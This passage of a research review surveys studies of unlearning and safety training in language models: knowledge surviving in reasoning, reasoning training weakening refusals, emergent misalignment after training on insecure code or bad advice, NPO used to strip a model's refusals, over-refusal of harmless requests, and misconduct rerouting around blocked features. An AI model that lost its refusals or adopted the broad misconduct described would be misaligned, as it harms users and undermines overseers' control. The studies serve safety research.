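They then trained another language model to find questions that an altered model could not answer. It wrote a question, the altered model replied, and a third model judged the reply. The question-writer earned the highest reward when a valid question got a gibberish reply, plus a bonus for varied questions. The researchers kept the questions that earned the top reward, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and any that could be answered from the forget set.

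They tested RMU, which pushes internal states in a random direction, on dangerous biology. They tested three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO on 50 harmful texts about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The table gives the share of replies that received the lowest score, 1 out of 10.

| Method | Neighbouring questions | Questions found by the search | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
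| Gradient ascent, with random answers and retain training | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changes on retain text | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO, with retain training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The 98.7% figure means that the RMU model failed 74 of 75 questions, but the researchers had kept those questions because the model failed them. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. The 45.7% for neighbouring questions is a much better guide to what a user might encounter, because the researchers didn't choose those questions for their difficulty.

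The search also found that different models failed in different ways. For RMU, the questions were nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related research, where earlier tests had already found heavy damage. For the other three methods, they ranged over cooking, history, law and mythical creatures. One model trained with gradient ascent, when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, repeated the word "here". These models had trained on a retain set, so including some protective term is not enough to prevent wide damage.

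Much of the damage came at the end of training. In one run, after 600 training steps, the model still gave harmful replies to 4% of the forget prompts and averaged 7.0 out of 10 on neighbouring questions. By step 740 the harmful replies had stopped, but the average had fallen to 3.4. The amount of damage varies a lot from run to run. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different form of training, the average score afterwards was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.

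Ko and colleagues tried to reverse the losses by training a damaged model on the questions it had failed. This raised its scores, but the model also gave harmful replies again, to 10% of the forget prompts after one form of training and 90% after another. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and restarting the unlearning. After three rounds, the model still failed 92% of the questions found by a new search.

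The researchers conclude that fixing one weakness creates others. The result fits that view, but a search that rewards failures will find them in any model that has some. To know how many failures the unlearning caused, the researchers would have to run an equally long search on the original model and compare the results.

### Why MMLU hardly moved

MMLU averages over many subjects and only tests whether a model can choose among given answers, which is much easier than writing one. A model may still choose the right option when it can no longer write coherent sentences.

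Dong and colleagues found this contrast in GPT-Neo, a very small language model with 125 million parameters. After moderate gradient ascent, its average score on six multiple-choice tests fell only from 50.3% to 48.9%, but a measure of how closely its writing resembled human text fell from 0.72 to 0.12. The model scored close to chance on some of the six tests from the start, so those scores had little room to fall.

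Ordinary MMLU questions also rarely mention the subject targeted for removal. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a question about dangerous knowledge before each MMLU question and graded only the answer to the second. A model altered with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU alone but 29.4% when the dangerous question came first, which is not much better than guessing. It correctly named chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but wrote nonsense when the prompt began with a harmless preface about biosecurity.

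Their own method moves the model's internal states for forbidden text towards those it produces for ordinary text, instead of in a random direction. A model altered this way scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% when the dangerous question came first. The two models scored almost the same on the standard test, but one did much better when a harmless question came close to the forbidden subject. Both faced the same prompts, so the extra text alone cannot explain the 13.6-point gap between them.

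### Failures that follow the form of an answer

The answer to a harmless request can also resemble forbidden text in its format. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied this in models that process both images and text. Their forget set contained harmful answers about pictures, many of them written as instructions. They extracted general patterns from these answers, such as numbered steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and wrote 800 requests that applied them to harmless subjects. In one request, the user had mixed baking soda with citric acid, packed the powder into a mould, and wanted the remaining steps for making a bath bomb.

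LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models tested, averaged 7.17 out of 10 on these requests before unlearning and 1.47 after RMU. On two of three general tests of image understanding, its scores fell only slightly or rose. After another method trained the model to refuse harmful requests, it also refused 32.5% of the harmless ones, and its average score fell to 3.96.

A numbered list, like an inference pattern, is used in many subjects, although it is a way of writing rather than a step of reasoning. RMU penalises everything in the model's response to forbidden text, including the parts that text has in common with a recipe. This would explain why the model lost the ability to give instructions about harmless things.

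The experiment does not fully establish that explanation. The harmless requests needed long answers, while two of the three general tests mostly need a word or a short phrase. RMU might have damaged all long answers, whatever their pattern. The experiment could have tested this with requests on the same subjects that called for equally long answers in a different form. You and colleagues also describe the problem as common to every standard method they tried, but their LLaVA results clearly support this for only two of the four methods. Of the other two, one barely reduced harmful answers, and the other, NPO, left a model that scored zero on all three general tests.

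Their remedy, SPAR, gives the explanation some support. It identifies the strongest general patterns in the model's internal states and subtracts them before applying the penalty, so the penalty falls mainly on the harmful content. It also trains the model on the forget texts with names and other specific words masked. With SPAR, LLaVA gave no harmful answers in the safety test and scored 7.07 on the harmless requests, almost as high as before.

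The same remedy backfired on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model. The model scored 7.16 on harmless requests but gave harmful answers to 80% of the test prompts, up from 17% before unlearning. You and colleagues suggest that the model's smaller internal states separate general patterns from harmful content less cleanly, and that SPAR may have misidentified the model's refusals as a general pattern. RMU stopped the harmful answers completely but reduced the score on harmless requests to 1.19. None of the five methods tested on this model both removed the harmful answers and kept the harmless ones intact.

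## Removing knowledge from models that reason step by step

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Removing a fact from such a model can eliminate it from the answers but leave it in the written reasoning. The removal can also damage the model's ability to reason about other subjects, and tests of factual recall would not detect that damage.

### Facts that survive in the reasoning

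In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) built a test from 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. They used other language models to write plausible reasoning for each question, then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, on the reasoning and the answers. They then tried several ways of making the model forget some of the fictional authors.

The table shows results for removing two authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score for forgetting means less of the content survived.

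| Training used to remove the authors | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Other knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the answers | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| "I don't know" as the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Uncertain reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A model trained only to answer "I don't know" usually did so, but its reasoning still contained nearly all the facts. Gradient ascent worked better on the reasoning than on the answers, probably because the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Training on uncertain reasoning gave the best balance, but its score for forgetting in the reasoning fell to 0.18 when there were 20 authors to remove.

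Some models that seemed to have forgotten facts about the authors revealed them when the researchers made the models answer without reasoning first. Training had taught the models to avoid the facts while reasoning but had not removed them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that facts also leak through questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model that doesn't name an author's home town might still name the river that runs through it.

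Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found similar leaks after using RMU to remove dangerous knowledge from two reasoning models. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 62% to 31% in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 31% in the 14-billion-parameter one. But 20% of the smaller model's written reasoning and 31% of the larger one's still contained relevant facts or pointed towards the right answer. The leaks barely fell when the researchers started each reply with an empty reasoning section or penalised words such as "wait" that signal further thought.

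### The effect on mathematics

Wang and colleagues then designed a method called R²MU, which adds two terms to RMU's loss:

L = L_RMU + α · L_reasoning + β · L_maths.

The first new term applies RMU's disruption to the model's reasoning about forget text. The second uses worked mathematics problems as an extra retain set. The numbers α and β set the strength of each term.

The researchers also tried the method without the mathematics term. The table gives the share of reasoning that leaked and the average score on three reasoning tests: AIME (competition mathematics), MATH-500 (also mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

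| Version | Leaks, smaller model | Reasoning score, smaller model | Leaks, larger model | Reasoning score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 48.9% |
| R²MU without mathematics | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.9% |
| R²MU with mathematics | 1.0% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

The smaller model solved none of the problems on the three tests when trained without the mathematics examples. Adding them restored nearly all of both models' ability, and neither model leaked more of the dangerous knowledge than before. The larger model's science score also recovered, from 17.7% to 48.0%, although the added examples contained only mathematics. The dangerous knowledge could therefore be separated from the ability to reason, and better training data repaired most of the damage to reasoning.

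The models still lost about as much general knowledge as under RMU. MMLU scores fell from 53.0% to 46.4% in the smaller model and from 73.4% to 68.4% in the larger one. A retain set of worked mathematics problems does little to protect facts about history or law, so a broader one might have reduced this loss too.

### Loops in place of reasoning

R²MU's low leak rates hide another problem, because the test counted irrelevant text as successful forgetting. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used R²MU to make a model forget authors from the *R-TOFU* test. On at least 95% of questions about those authors, the model's reasoning broke down, typically into repeated fragments that never led to an answer. A model can therefore keep its mathematical ability and still be unable to say coherently that it doesn't know something.

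Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, argue that such failures occur because unlearning methods penalise the forbidden text without specifying what should replace it. In their tests, gradient ascent moved probability from the true fact to other facts, so the model made things up. Training on refusals changed the answer but left the reasoning before it mostly unchanged. R²MU's disruption spread to the moment when the model has to stop reasoning and begin its answer, which explains the loops.

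In one method, a second language model rewrites the reasoning in which the original model reveals a fact, so that it reads naturally but ends in uncertainty. The original model is then trained on the rewritten reasoning. Afterwards, it reportedly reveals such facts far less often and keeps its ability to reason about other subjects.

Maccoby and Wang leave the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for leaks. At the first leak, their system interrupts the reasoning, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards "I don't know", and lets the model continue. This eliminated the loops and kept the facts out of the answers.

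These remedies show that the loops are avoidable, but they are better evidence that the knowledge was suppressed than that it was removed. The filter leaves all the knowledge in the model, and anyone with the parameters can run the model without the filter. Training on uncertain reasoning changes the parameters, but a model can learn to express uncertainty about a fact it still stores.

### What it costs to teach refusal

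Developers more often train a model to refuse harmful requests than to forget the subject. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects reasoning. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary assistant on examples of reasoning. They trained it on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before each response.

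| Version of the model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than the assistant had before any reasoning training. Its score on the 30 AIME problems fell from 12 correct answers to 4.

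This result doesn't clearly support Soares's argument that blocking general habits of thought would cripple an AI, because the training did more than block harmful requests. Every DirectRefusal example also taught the model to stop after a short, fixed thought, which would hurt its mathematics if the habit spread. SafeChain kept the long reasoning and did much less damage, but it left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did.

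Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) even defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves the question open by defining it as

tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁),

where J₀ and J₁ are the model's reasoning scores before and after safety training. Under this definition, one model that learns to refuse without losing any reasoning ability would be enough to show that the tax is avoidable.

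*Safety Tax* already hinted that safety training does less damage to reasoning when the style of the examples is familiar to the model. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA scores of two of the three models tested by 7 and 8 points, but lowered the score of the third, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style was probably familiar. However, the DeepSeek model that was tested also became only slightly safer, as its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

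### Refusal without the loss

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar wording caused the loss of reasoning ability. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Ordinary training on the original examples cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%, and the model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests.

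They then combined the rewritten examples with QLoRA, a form of training that uses less memory and limits how much the model changes. This model's reasoning score was now 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training, while safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%.

It is less clear that the rewriting was necessary. Training with QLoRA on the original examples left all three safety scores unchanged. That run apparently taught the model nothing about refusing, so it is a poor comparison.

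Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, largely avoided the loss using the original DirectRefusal examples. Their method, LoRA, keeps each table of parameters fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can adjust 25 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts only 10,000.

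A rank-1 update was enough to make three reasoning models about as safe as ordinary training made them. Their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals, with small losses in a few cases. Much of the damage reported in *Safety Tax* therefore came from changing far more of the model than refusal required, and it could be avoided by restricting the update as well as by using better data.

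Xue and Mirzasoleiman also studied a simple linear model that learns a new skill after an old one. They proved that ordinary training can wipe out the old skill even if the two skills use completely separate features. A drop in reasoning after safety training is therefore not enough to show that reasoning and refusal are entangled. With LoRA, the error on the old skill is at most about

C × (r − r₀) / d,

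where r is the rank used, r₀ is the rank the new skill needs, and d measures how many directions the old skill is spread across. C is the error of a model that has not learned the old skill at all. If the rank is one too high, the limit is 83% of C when d is 1.2, but less than 1% when d is 118.5.

The theory assumes that the skills use separate features, so it cannot show that reasoning and refusal do. It also predicts that LoRA will fail when the old skill is concentrated in few directions. LoRA did give a poor trade-off when the researchers used it to teach refusal to a small assistant that was not a reasoning model. They suggest that following instructions is less complex than reasoning, which is plausible but hard to verify.

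Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B refused none of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, but refused about half of them after ordinary training on DirectRefusal. A dataset that also included harmless requests reduced these refusals to about a fifth, so better data helped here too. But the model trained on that dataset still gave harmful answers in 40% of cases on one safety test.

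### Reasoning practice that weakens refusals

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models became more willing to help with harmful requests when they reasoned more. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy in mathematics from 12% to 43% and its rate of harmful answers from 8% to 23%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmful answers nearly doubled although accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, so better mathematics alone does not explain the increase in harmful answers.

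Training on harmless problems had a similar effect. The researchers trained eight models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. To check whether the wording of the problems caused the increase, they made a version in which the model only had to copy text from the question. Training on this version barely changed the rate of harmful answers.

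The style of reasoning mattered more than its length. The researchers had a language model rewrite a set of long solutions in two versions. One contained lazy habits, such as looking for quick confirmation of a first guess or following only part of an instruction, and the other avoided them. Training on the lazy version increased harmful answers in all eight models, by 22 points in Qwen3-4B. Training on the careful version reduced them in five models, by 6 points in Qwen3-4B.

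For most of these models, training on the careful solutions removed the damage or even made them safer. Mixtral-8x7B was a clear exception, with a rise of 29 points after the careful solutions and 36 after the lazy ones, so something besides lazy reasoning must have weakened its refusals.

### Parts that reasoning and refusal share

To look for an explanation, Yan and colleagues compared each model's activity on harmful requests with its activity on reworded versions that made it refuse more clearly, and picked out the neurons whose activity rose most. When they set these neurons to zero, harmful answers rose by 13 percentage points on average and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 points. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons, harmful answers fell by 2 points and accuracy in mathematics fell by 7.

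The extra loss of 11 points suggests that refusal and mathematics share some neurons, much as sums and dates do in Llama-3.1-8B. But the selected neurons may be important for everything. Testing the models on unrelated tasks, such as translation, and comparing the selected neurons with equally active random ones would each help rule this out.

The researchers also tracked how these neurons changed during mathematics training. They combined the fall in activity on harmful requests (a) and the rise in activity on mathematics (b) into one score, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only when both are large. Across four models, the score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. But in OLMo2-1B the correlation was almost as high for random neurons, and in Phi3.5-Mini the score's correlation was only 0.30.

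Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found that the effect is less general than the earlier work suggested. They looked for cases where reasoning training made a model less safe without making it worse at reasoning. This happened when they trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 reasoning examples, which roughly doubled the models' rates of harmful answers. It did not happen with the 14-billion-parameter version or two models from other families, or when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a different mathematics dataset.

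In the two affected models, the researchers found one direction in the internal states that separated refusing from complying, and another that separated correct from incorrect reasoning. The average cosine between them was about −0.13, or an angle of 97 degrees. Moving a state 10 units towards better reasoning would move it only 1.3 units away from refusal. The two abilities can share neurons but still use largely separate combinations of them.

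The affected models could still recognise harmful requests. A probe could distinguish these requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but another probe could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Reasoning training had disrupted the step from recognising harm to refusing.

Because the directions are nearly independent, a developer can try to protect one while training the other. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty equal to the average of d² over selected layers, where d is how far training has moved a layer's state along the refusal direction. They did not directly penalize movement in other directions.

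| Model | Version | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 10.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary reasoning training | 20.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Training with the penalty | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary reasoning training | 25.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training with the penalty | 11.3% | 31.3% |

In these two models, the penalty prevented most of the damage to refusals without any change to the training data, but it lowered science scores by a few points. Mathematics scores varied too much between runs to show a clear loss.

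In the smaller model, the researchers first applied the penalty to seven layers. Movement along the refusal direction almost disappeared in those layers but persisted in later ones, and refusals recovered only when the penalty covered 14 layers. This resembles the stand-in problem, because training produced the same change in layers that the penalty did not cover.

The larger model's recovery was less reassuring, because it became safer mainly by using long reasoning less often. Most of the harmful answers had come after long reasoning, so the penalty partly restored the model's refusals by suppressing the habit that the training was meant to teach.

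## Training on one subject that changes conduct in others

Just as practice at mathematics can weaken a model's refusals, training on one bad habit can change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, naming it emergent misalignment, and studied it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

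How often this happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected, but 6% on 48 they fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

Developers also use narrow training to add or remove safeguards, and the effects of that training could spread in the same way.

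### Removing refusals in one subject

A security company might want a model that answers questions about computer attacks but still refuses other dangerous requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to produce such models from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected each model's own refusals in one subject and used NPO to make them less likely, without showing the model any harmful answers.

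They did this separately for cybersecurity and for safety, by which they meant requests about physical harm, such as how to make a nail bomb. Then they measured refusals in seven subjects. For bias, saying that a leading question had no clear answer also counted as a refusal. The table gives Mistral's refusal rates as percentages.

| Subject | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with a retain set |
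|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals seriously damaged only safety. Removing safety refusals did much more damage, and cybersecurity refusals fell by 57 points, as much as safety refusals did. In Qwen, both fell by about 80 points. When a user asked that model whether their Buddhist or Muslim friend was the religious extremist, it suggested the Muslim friend.

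MMLU scores fell by about one point at most. The researchers had stopped training before scores on five MMLU subjects could fall by 3%, so the small drop partly reflects how they chose the models.

To find out why safety spread further, they examined the original models. They gave each model 200 prompts per subject, recorded its fifth-layer internal state at the end of each prompt, and found the main direction in which each subject's states varied. In Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the states for safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with the states for every other subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal states before narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer each test question afterwards.

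Overlap is not the whole explanation, because Mistral's refusals of toxic requests hardly fell. The safety prompts also came from four tests, rather than one for cybersecurity, and may have taught a broader lesson. In Qwen, the researchers used LoRA for cybersecurity but had to retrain all of the parameters for safety, so the damage could spread more widely.

They made that change because LoRA had produced an odd result. When someone asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, the altered Qwen wrote a short program that always returned "False". NPO had made the usual wording of the refusal less probable, but the program amounted to the same refusal.

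### How much the retain set repaired

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety experiment with a retain set, which contained refusals from the other subjects and some harmless requests. In Mistral, the average refusal rate over the six other subjects had fallen from 60% to 31% without the retain set, and it recovered to 50% with it. In Qwen, the rate had fallen from 67% to 35% and recovered only to 47%. The researchers say a retain set can largely restore the model's good conduct, but this overstates the recovery in Qwen, and the recovery on bias in both models.

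The researchers got better results when they removed safety refusals by training directly on harmful answers that another model had written. With a retain set, Mistral then refused only 28% of safety requests but an average of 69% in the other subjects, where it had originally refused fewer. Refusals in one subject can therefore be separated from the rest, and some of the damage under NPO was incidental. However, this method lowered Mistral's MMLU score by three points and Qwen's by almost nine.

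These tests measured whether a model refused, not whether it had become malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as related but distinct failures. A model that explains how to break into a computer may only be following instructions, but GPT-4o volunteered harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Removing a piece of knowledge from a model can also damage its refusals. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) reports that using gradient ascent to make a model forget a secret destroyed its refusals, and that negative preference optimization (NPO) did less harm.

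### The task matters more than the subject

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested what determines where bad conduct spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they trained a copy of a model on harmful responses, then tested that copy on all 12.

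Bad conduct usually spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. For example, a model trained to be a harmful medical tutor was likely to be a harmful finance tutor too. Bad conduct also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling people what to do.

Some tasks leave little room for misconduct. It is hard, for example, to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. Prompts that left more room did produce more harmful answers. But every model was tested on the same prompts, so differences between prompts cannot explain why each model tended to behave worst on the task it had been trained on.

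The researchers found the same pattern in a small model they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two possible answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They taught the model to give one answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other on one task in one subject. The model also switched answers on the same task in other subjects, but much less often on different tasks, even in similar subjects. Neither answer was harmful, so this kind of spread does not require the model to have any idea of bad conduct.

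The change spread more widely when the task was one the small model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model may perform such tasks with computations shared across subjects. These would resemble the shared neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, although the comparison covered only six tasks. Shared computations may also help explain the results for refusals, since refusing is much the same task whatever the subject.

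### Repairs that only work on ordinary questions

Askin and colleagues could undo most of the damage by training on good responses from almost any of the 12 combinations. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the apparently rapid repair in its own experiments disappeared after controlling for response length.

Repairs can also leave bad conduct in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers to the same questions as Python code, 25% were misaligned. Code-related prompts could also still trigger bad conduct when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 good conversations.

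This is surface suppression of conduct rather than knowledge. Mushtaq and colleagues did not test for it, so some of the refusals they restored might disappear if a request looked like their unlearning prompts.

### Training a model to say what it does not believe

Harmless falsehoods can also change a model's conduct. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then make them progressively more wrong. A mild error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each.

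As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60%, with little loss of general ability. The trained models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The reader of "AGI Ruin" predicted a similar split for the false sum, but did not predict that the AI would also behave differently elsewhere.

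Extremely wrong answers are also absurd, and absurdity might cause bad conduct whatever the model believes. A second experiment partly deals with this by teaching the same false fact in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit it was false, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. Training on the story-based answers produced less misconduct for 11 of 12 facts, and the models usually behaved worst when their internal states still favoured the truth.

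Training a model on a detailed false world therefore looks like a safer way to plant a false belief than training it to repeat a denial. However, the researchers did not test the synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

### Finding the features to block

If broad misconduct depends on a few patterns inside a model, a developer might be able to block those patterns during training. The first difficulty is finding them, because an internal state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of about 4,000 numbers, and one number rarely has a clear meaning by itself.

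A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks this internal state h into simpler parts, called features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature, which is zero or more. Training makes the sum match the original state while keeping most strengths at zero. There are many more features than numbers in the state. Only a few features are active at once, so researchers can often work out what one represents from the text that activates it.

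*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one such feature in GPT-4o, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made the model more likely to misbehave.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for the 20th of its 32 layers:

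1. They trained a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it misbehaved on other subjects too. They then compared it with the original and picked the 250 features that had strengthened most and the 250 that had weakened most.
2. They changed these features one at a time, to see whether each could make the original model misbehave and make the damaged copy behave better.
3. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects that did not make too many answers incoherent.

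### A one-sided penalty

The researchers then went back to the original model and trained it on the bad advice again, with a penalty on those 20 features. For a feature that strengthens with misconduct, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's strength in the model during training, z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same text, and λ sets how strict the block is. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that weaken with misconduct, the rule works the other way round.

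This blocks growth in a feature but not its normal use. If one of the features represented villains, for example, the model could still use it to understand a novel.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after the financial training. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21%, with almost no increase in incoherent answers. Setting λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the 20th avoided most of this incoherence.

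Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained the model on other kinds of bad advice or on insecure code. Across six kinds of training, one setting reduced misconduct by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, so the result depended on which features the researchers chose.

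The model was trained to give bad advice or write insecure code, and it could learn this narrow kind of bad conduct without the broad kind, even though ordinary training produced both. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu judged general quality by whether answers were coherent and whether the model refused. They did not test mathematics or general knowledge, where earlier experiments found damage in models that seemed undamaged on other measures.

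### When a block goes further

Nadaf tried a complete block on Qwen2.5-14B. To find out what to remove, he had the model process the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. He derived a small set of directions from the differences between the model's internal states in the two cases, then removed those directions from its internal states throughout training on bad advice.

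When Nadaf removed the directions during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Both results came from the same ratings of how harmful the answers were, so the second is not independent evidence of damage. Still, unlike the penalty on 20 features, Nadaf's method did not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. The two experiments used different models, which may also have contributed to the difference. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misconduct fell by about a third.

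Steering a model away from a pattern during training can make its conduct worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering its internal states away from a direction linked to misconduct. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Random steering did not cause this rise, which they explain as training compensating for the steering. In another experiment, they removed the direction instead of steering against it, and misconduct fell from 21% to 10%.

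### Misconduct returns by another route

The 93% reduction came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misconduct gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the misconduct did not come from the model strengthening the blocked features again.

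To test whether the layers above the block had learned to produce misconduct on their own, the researchers froze those layers and repeated the training. The misconduct still returned. Then, as the model that had started misbehaving again wrote each token, they replaced its state at the 20th layer with the original model's state. Misconduct fell to zero, although the later layers were unchanged. The model must therefore have been carrying the signal for misconduct through the blocked layer by some other route.

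A new search of that layer found other features that could influence misconduct, with about 60% of the average effect of the first 20. Blocking a combined set of 100 features kept misconduct lower during longer training. The new features substituted for the old ones, and a developer who blocked only a fixed list would have missed them.

This experiment is the closest so far to blocking a single pattern of thought, and it partly supports the argument in *Deep Deceptiveness*. But the rerouting happened because the training data kept rewarding bad advice, not because the model reasoned its way around the block while in use. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could also choose what to block by studying a copy that already misbehaved. A developer trying to prevent a kind of deception no model has yet shown would have no such copy.

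## Leaving knowledge out during training instead of removing it afterwards

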